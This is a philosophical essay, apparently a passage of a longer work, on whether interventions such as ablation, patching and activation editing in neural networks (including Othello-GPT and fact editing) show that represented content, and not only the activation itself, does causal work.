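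Fodor and McLaughlin have a point, because arithmetic alone can't show that a vector has parts. We wrote (2, 0) as (1, 1) + (1, −1), but it is also (3, 1) + (−1, −1), and infinitely many other sums give the same result. If appearing in such a sum were enough to make a vector a part, every vector would be a part of every other.

But the pattern for John as lover is more than one term in a possible sum. Changing the lover from John to Mary changes the activation by (0, 0, −2, −2), whoever is loved. Removing the pattern for John as lover, (1, 1, 1, 1), from (2, 0, 0, 2) lowers the later unit from 4 to 0 and leaves the pattern for Mary as loved intact. So John's being the lover is a separate cause of the later unit's value. Someone can still object that the unit only added 2, 0, 0 and 2, but that objection applies to every coarse property, including the inequality of h₁ and h₂, so it isn't a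 special problem for superposition.

A more specific difficulty is that the network has no single direction for John that it uses in every thought about him. He contributes (1, 1, 1, 1) as lover and (1, −1, 1, −1) as loved, and these are perpendicular. Egan discusses a similar case, in which Smolensky acknowledged that the patterns for coffee in a cup and coffee in a jar share only a family resemblance. Martin Davies argued that, according to common sense, a thinker must use one common state whenever she uses a concept, so a being with such a network wouldn't be a thinker. Egan replies that common sense doesn't include any view about what mastering a concept involves.

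In the four-unit example, an engineer can remove John from both roles by removing two directions together. "John is involved" is a coarser property than "John is the lover", and a later unit might respond to one but not the other.

### Which directions count?

The result in the train and hotel example depends on the two directions it assumed. Suppose we describe the activation (2, 0) with the directions (1, 1) and (1, 0) instead. The only way to make (2, 0) from these is to add zero times (1, 1) and two times (1, 0). The train feature now has a strength of 0, though its direction hasn't changed, and the sum unit's value of 2 comes entirely from the other feature. Both descriptions are exact, so the problem of choosing a mapping remains even if we allow only linear ones.

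A single activation can't settle which directions to treat as features, but the rest of the network can help. If changing the input to say that the hotel is closed always moves the activation along (1, −1), and changing it to say that the train has stopped moves it along (1, 1), those directions match how the input affects the activation. If later units also read the two directions separately, that is another reason to treat them as separate features. So even when the engineer wants to know which feature caused one output, her evidence for choosing these features comes from other runs.

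Directions are also harder to separate when a layer has more features than units. The directions of three features in two units can't all be perpendicular. If they are 120 degrees apart, an activation of strength 1 along one of them scores −0.5 along each of the others. Suppose only the train feature is active, and the engineer removes another feature's direction by setting the activation's score along it to 0. The train feature's score then falls from 1 to 0.75. A later unit that responds to any score above 0.5 would still respond, but the output of one that copies the score would fall by a quarter. Whether the features are separate causes can therefore depend on how sensitive later units are to changes in the scores.

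Trained networks sometimes do keep features separate. The search for rotated directions found this in the network that Geiger and colleagues trained to compare two pairs, but that network had only two relations to keep separate, and its designers knew what to look for.

In 2026 experiments on language models, both the joint replacements in *Wired for Overconfidence* and Ahmad and colleagues' work on counterweights showed that one component's contribution depended on what had been done to others. These experiments altered components or neurons, not directions within a shared set of units. They still show why it isn't enough to check that removing one direction leaves another at its original strength. Later layers may respond differently to the direction that remains.

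To show that two directions in a language model are separate causes, an engineer would have to remove each in turn and check that its effects disappear while the other's continue. She would then have to remove both, in case either compensates when the other is removed.

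## Does what an activation represents do any causal work?

In the model of Clouseau, removing the direction (1, 1) lowered the sum unit from 2 to 0. We called that direction the train feature because it registered that the train was out of service. If it had registered that the bakery was shut, removing it would still have lowered the sum unit by the same amount.

Philosophers distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation, the internal state that carries it, from its *content*, what it represents. Here the vehicle is the activation's strength along (1, 1), and the content is that the train is out of service. Ablation and patching change vehicles. A vehicle might have its effects partly because of its content, or the content might make no difference, just as the meaning of the soprano's word made no difference to the glass.

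### Dretske's coin

The problem is most serious for externalists, who hold that content depends partly on a thinker's history or surroundings. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lilian is thinking about a tree in the quad. Externalists say her brain state is about the tree because she stands in the right relation to it. The same kind of brain state in someone with a different history might be about something else, or about nothing.

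Fred Dretske compared content with the value of a coin. Suppose someone puts a quarter into a vending machine. Only a coin from a United States mint counts as a quarter, but the machine responds only to features such as shape and weight, so a good counterfeit would work equally well. The machine's makers can rely on these features because objects that have them are nearly always quarters. The quarter therefore works the machine because of features like its shape and weight, not because it came from a mint.

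Neurons seem to be like the machine. They respond to the electrical and chemical state of their neighbours, regardless of where that state came from. If a state's content depends on where the state came from, it is hard to see how that content could affect what a neuron does next.

### Two networks with the same weights

We can build a matching case for networks. Suppose two laboratories each train a network to compare two pairs, and both end up with the weights of the small network. In the first laboratory, the inputs come from a camera, with 0 for a circle and 1 for a square. In the second, they come from a microphone, with 0 for a low note and 1 for a high one. The networks start from the same random weights and by chance receive the same numbers in the same order, so each training step adjusts their weights identically.

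When the input is (1, 0, 0, 0), the first two hidden units have the values (1, 0) in both networks. According to an externalist, in one network these values represent that two shapes differ, and in the other they represent that two notes differ.

| | Shape network | Note network |
|---|---|---|
| Values of the first two hidden units | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Content, for an externalist | the first two shapes differ | the first two notes differ |
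| Output | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Output after patching in (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Output after patching in (0, 1) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Output if someone swaps the first square for a circle | 0 | 0.01 |
| Output if someone swaps the first high note for a low one | 0.01 | 0 |

Every possible patch has the same numerical effect in both networks, because the output depends only on the input numbers, the weights and the values the engineer patches in. The results therefore fit equally well whether the activation represents shapes or notes. Changing what it represents while keeping the same vehicle would change none of the numbers. So patching alone cannot show that an activation has its effects because of its content, as externalists understand content.

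The experiments in the last two rows do distinguish the networks. Swapping a shape changes the output of one, and swapping a note changes the output of the other. These experiments reveal what causes the activation, which is evidence about its content. But once the units have the values (1, 0), the rest of the run is the same whether a shape or a note produced those values.

Someone might reply that content passes the counterfactual test, because if the units had not represented a difference, the output would not have been positive. This is true on ordinary runs where the second pair is the same, just as Lilian would not have reached out if she hadn't believed there was water in front of her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that such counterfactuals hold because a person's internal states vary reliably with what she believes.

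But the coin can pass the same test. Suppose Gus has one quarter in his pocket, and everything else in there is a key or a button. If the thing he put in the machine had not been a quarter, the machine would not have worked. That doesn't show that the minting mattered. The counterfactual is true because the nearest alternatives to a quarter happen to have the wrong shape, and it would be false if Gus also carried counterfeits.

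#### Answers about shapes

Another reply is that content has its own effect, as with the belief that made an arm movement count as hailing a cab. Similarly, the content of the shape network's hidden units would explain why its output is an answer about shapes.

But this connection may come from how we describe the two events. Once we know that the hidden units concern shapes, we call the output an answer about shapes. If the engineer moved the first network's cable to a microphone and trained everyone to use it for notes, we would eventually redescribe both the hidden units and the output, but neither redescription would have caused the other.

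### How the weights came to be that way

Dretske thought that content does causal work. Lockery and Stich illustrate his worry about this with Fred, who walks into the kitchen because he wants a drink and believes he will find one there. Fred also walks there because his muscles contract in response to signals from his nervous system. It looks as if biology will eventually explain everything he does without appealing to his reasons.

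Dretske answered by distinguishing a *triggering cause*, which sets off an event, from a *structuring cause*, which explains why a system is arranged so that one event sets off another. When Lilian raises her hand to get the teacher's attention, a brain state triggers the movement through its intrinsic features alone. But that state came to control her hand while she was learning, because it indicated that raising her hand would get attention. For Dretske, her behaviour is the whole process in which the brain state causes the movement, so what the state indicated helps explain her behaviour.

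In the shape network, the values (1, 0) triggered the positive output. Training explains why unequal values lead to a positive output. The units were unequal when the first two shapes differed, and the correct answer depended on whether those shapes differed, so adjustments that made later layers use the inequality reduced the error. On Dretske's view, this is how the content of the units could matter.

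A patch can't test this claim, because it leaves the trained weights unchanged. An engineer would have to change the training. She could keep the first layer fixed and retrain the later layers from their original starting weights, with correct answers that no longer depend on the first pair. If h₁ and h₂ then had no effect on the later layers, she would have evidence that the link between those units and the correct answer had shaped the original weights.

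Even this experiment wouldn't show that *shapes* mattered. Critics of Dretske object that learning, too, responds only to local features of the brain, and the two laboratories illustrate their point. The training procedure received numbers, and it made the same adjustments whether those numbers came from shapes or notes. Dretske could reply that the numbers in the first laboratory varied as they did because the shapes varied, so different shapes would have led to different weights. His account then depends on such counterfactuals being enough for causal relevance, which the coin example gave us reason to doubt.

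Critics also object that structuring causes act too early, since training is over by the time the input (1, 0, 0, 0) arrives. What the units indicated during training may explain why the network has these weights, but we usually think a belief makes a difference when someone acts on it. This objection matters less to an engineer than to a philosopher of action. The engineer may well want to know why a network responds to unequal values as it does, and the history of its training is a good answer. But that answer is about the network and would be the same for every run.

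### Content as a role inside the network

The discussion so far has assumed that the two networks represent different things. Some philosophers hold that a state's content depends on the role it plays within a system. The hidden units play the same role in both networks, so on this view they have the same content, perhaps "the first two items differ".

Geiger and colleagues combine this idea with the assumption that a system's inputs and outputs already have contents, and ask how the states in between get theirs. In their algorithm for comparing pairs, the variable for the second pair represents sameness because it comes between inputs that stand for two faces and an output that stands for "yes" or "no". The units that carry this variable in the network inherit its content.

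On this account, the content in the two laboratories has two parts. The causal role inside the network supplies the relation, *differ*, and the camera or microphone supplies the things related. Patching is relevant to the first part because it can test the causal relations that make up the role. The argument about identical weights still applies to the second part, which comes from outside the network.

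The part that the two networks share may not really be content. A quarter and a perfect counterfeit share a shape and a weight, but it would be odd to call these a "narrow value". Philosophers who believe in *narrow content*, a kind of content that intrinsic duplicates must share, face the same objection. What the networks share is more like content than the coins' shape and weight are like value, because both networks track the relation described by "the first two items differ". But that description isn't true or false until we say what the items are.

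The explanation may also be empty. Suppose that representing a difference just *is* being in a state that differing inputs cause and that causes a positive output when the second pair is the same. Then we explain nothing by saying that the state caused the positive output because it represented a difference. Davidson answered a similar objection about reasons and actions by pointing out that "the cause of the fire caused the fire" is uninformative but true, and that we can always describe the cause in another way, such as "the match's igniting". An engineer can likewise describe the state as one in which h₁ + h₂ is above zero. But this describes the vehicle, so the informative explanation no longer mentions content.

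### Information, use and error

Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023 that researchers can test whether a network represents something. As Geiger and colleagues summarise her criteria, a vehicle represents a property in the context of a task if it meets three conditions:

- *Information*: the vehicle carries information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform the task.
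- *Misrepresentation*: the vehicle can represent the property incorrectly.

The first two hidden units of the shape network appear to meet all three. On ordinary runs, they are unequal exactly when the first two shapes differ. Changing them from (1, 0) to (0, 0) changes the answer when the shapes in the second pair match. If the engineer writes 1 into h₁ on a run with four circles, the units register a difference that isn't there, and the network wrongly outputs 0.01.

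The criteria give the right content for each laboratory. In the first, the units carry information about shapes and not about notes. But only the information criterion separates the two contents, and an engineer applies it by comparing activations with the world. Patching tests how a network uses its activations, and it gives the same results in both networks.

The phrase "uses the information" can also mislead, because information is not a substance and "plays no causal role", as Yetman points out in *Representation in large language models*. On his account, a system exploits information when its behaviour can depend on the vehicle in a way that suits the content. He can use a map of Toronto to find his way around or to soak up spilled milk, but only the first use depends on what the map shows. This definition of use is helpful, and it still makes the vehicle the cause of the behaviour.

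Millière and Buckner think the third criterion needs more than an experiment. Suppose a neural state in a frog occurs when a fly passes, and sometimes also when a bee does. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "fly or bee" and is never wrong. To say the frog has made a mistake, we need a standard of correctness, which philosophers usually find in the state's function. Evolution may have selected the state for detecting flies. For a network, training or a designer's intentions could supply the function.

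The same doubt applies to the run with four circles. We said that the units wrongly registered a difference, but someone could say that they correctly registered that "the shapes differ or an engineer has written a 1". No patch can rule out this second description, because it was constructed to fit every patch. The first is better because it fits what the network was trained to do, so we need facts from outside the run even to identify an error.

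### Editing a board

The best-known attempt to edit what a network represents used the board game Othello, in which players capture discs by trapping them between their own. In 2023, Kenneth Li and others trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3". They didn't give it the rules or show it a board. The model has 25 million parameters, and over 99% of the moves it predicts are legal, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). Predicting legal moves from the list alone is hard because one move can change the colour of many discs. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the question is whether the model was exploiting superficial statistics or keeping a record of the board.

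The researchers trained probes to read the board from the model's activations. The probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7%. But these probes were non-linear, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a non-linear probe might have computed the board rather than read it. The activations could have held just the list of moves, and the probe could have learned the rules during training.

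So the researchers edited the activations until the probe read a slightly different board, for example with one disc flipped, and let the model continue. Its predictions changed to moves that were legal on the edited board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) explains that the edits changed the activations for the most recent move in several layers at once, though editing a single layer also had some effect. The model seems to build its record of the board over many layers and to use that record before it is complete.

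#### Black and white, or mine and yours?

Later in 2023, Neel Nanda and others found that linear probes could read the board after all if they classified discs as "mine" (belonging to the player whose turn it is) or "yours" instead of black or white. Adding or subtracting the corresponding directions changed the predicted moves in the same way as the earlier edits.

This finding bears on what the direction represents. The players alternate, so a disc that stays black is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. If the direction represents "black", adding it should make the model treat the square as black on every turn. If it represents "mine", adding it should make the model treat the square as black on Black's turns and white on White's. Interventions can therefore provide evidence against one account of what a direction represents when a rival account predicts different effects.

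Editing experiments can't distinguish between contents that predict the same effects. Othello's rules and opening position stay the same if we reflect the board in the diagonal from a1 to h8, which swaps f5 and e6. Suppose a second team recorded the mirror image of every game in the training data and numbered the squares in mirror-image order. Its data would be numerically identical, so training from the same starting weights would produce an identical model. A direction that stood for "f5 is mine" in the first model would stand for "e6 is mine" in the second, even though every edit would have the same numerical effect in both.

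*MetaOthello* (2026) studied transformers that had learned more than one version of Othello. To flip or erase a disc, the researchers took the vector that a probe used for the desired state of a square, multiplied it by 5, and added it to the activations at every layer. They warn that editing every layer may change more than intended. Vectors from a probe for the classic game worked with comparable accuracy on boards from a variant called DelFlank, even though the two games' probes were only moderately similar. So the same change to a vehicle can have a suitable effect under two sets of rules. Unlike the two laboratories, these games differ in structure, and experiments on the model could reveal the difference.

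Other researchers found that the model seems to use the board by combining many local rules, some of which conflict, a pattern known as a "bag of heuristics". This is evidence against a single compact procedure for playing Othello. It is compatible with the claim that the board directions affect the predicted moves, because local rules can use those directions too.

### From edited boards to causal powers

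Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), use these experiments to argue that language models have genuine representations. Fodor had required representations to have causal powers, and Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether the states that probes find might be epiphenomenal. They conclude that the edits provide "direct evidence of the causal effectiveness of LLM representations". Their inference has roughly four steps:

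1. Probes can read the board from Othello-GPT's activations.
2. When researchers edit the activations so that the probes read another board, the predicted moves fit that board.
3. So the activations that carry information about the board help to cause the predicted moves.
4. So the model's representations of the board have causal powers.

Step 3, which concerns vehicles, is well supported. Step 4 follows if "representations" means vehicles that have contents, in the same way that Gus's quarter had the power to work the machine. This reading is enough for Goldstein and Levinstein to answer the worry about epiphenomenal states. But if step 4 means that the activations affect the moves *because* they represent the board, the argument needs another premise.

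If content is a causal role inside the model, the edits support the claim that whatever content the role determines has effects. But the role doesn't determine whether a direction stands for f5 or e6. Goldstein and Levinstein accept a similar point, that structure may not be enough to fix truth conditions, since different things in the world can stand in the same pattern of relations.

The other possible premise, Dretske's, is that training gave the activations their effects because of what they indicated. Goldstein and Levinstein argue separately that training resembles natural selection, since it keeps weights that reduce the model's errors. Unlike mutation, gradient descent doesn't make random changes, but they argue that this doesn't affect whether a state has a function. If they are right, the board directions may have the function of tracking discs, though the evidence for this would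 come from the history of training rather than from the edits.

It is also unclear which function training selects for. Millière and Buckner observe that predicting the next word seems to give a model's states the function of tracking features of text. They report a proposal by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière that later training on human preferences can select for tracking the world, because people reward factually accurate answers. Othello-GPT had no such training, and the positions of the discs follow from the list of moves, so one could describe each board direction as tracking a complicated property of the list instead of the state of the board. Editing the model could not show which description is correct.

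#### Facts and truth in language models

The same gap appears in work on models of ordinary text. In 2022, Kevin Meng and others edited a language model so that its output located the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The edited model also generated text in which people walking to the tower pass the Brandenburg Gate. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, treats such results as preliminary evidence of *tacit knowledge*, which requires internal structures that guide behaviour and that we can describe in terms of meaning. The edit is good evidence for such a structure because its effects spread sensibly to related answers. But a structure can guide behaviour and be correctly described in terms of meaning without guiding behaviour in virtue of that meaning.

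The neurons that Ahmad and colleagues altered in their 2026 experiments are a harder case. They carried most of the effect on a language model's verdict about whether a statement was true, but they may not represent truth. They might instead respond to how familiar a statement sounds. Millière and Buckner describe earlier work in which probes for truth did worse than chance on the negations of the statements they were trained on. Those probes had apparently learned something that usually accompanies truth, such as being a simple, positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

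Millière and Buckner propose a way to test for misrepresentation once we have a theory of what a state is supposed to represent. Suppose a model gives a singular subject a plural verb, and a probe reads "plural" from the model's activations. If changing the activation to "singular" corrects the verb, we have some evidence that the model had misrepresented the subject.

Suppose a model wrongly calls a familiar falsehood true, and an engineer corrects its answer by lowering the activation of one of these neurons. The neuron may have represented truth, in which case its activation was an error. Or it may have represented familiarity, in which case its activation was accurate and later layers wrongly treated familiar statements as true. Lowering the activation would correct the answer either way. To tell which property the neuron represented, the engineer would have to test it on unfamiliar truths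 and familiar falsehoods, and decide what training had selected it to track.
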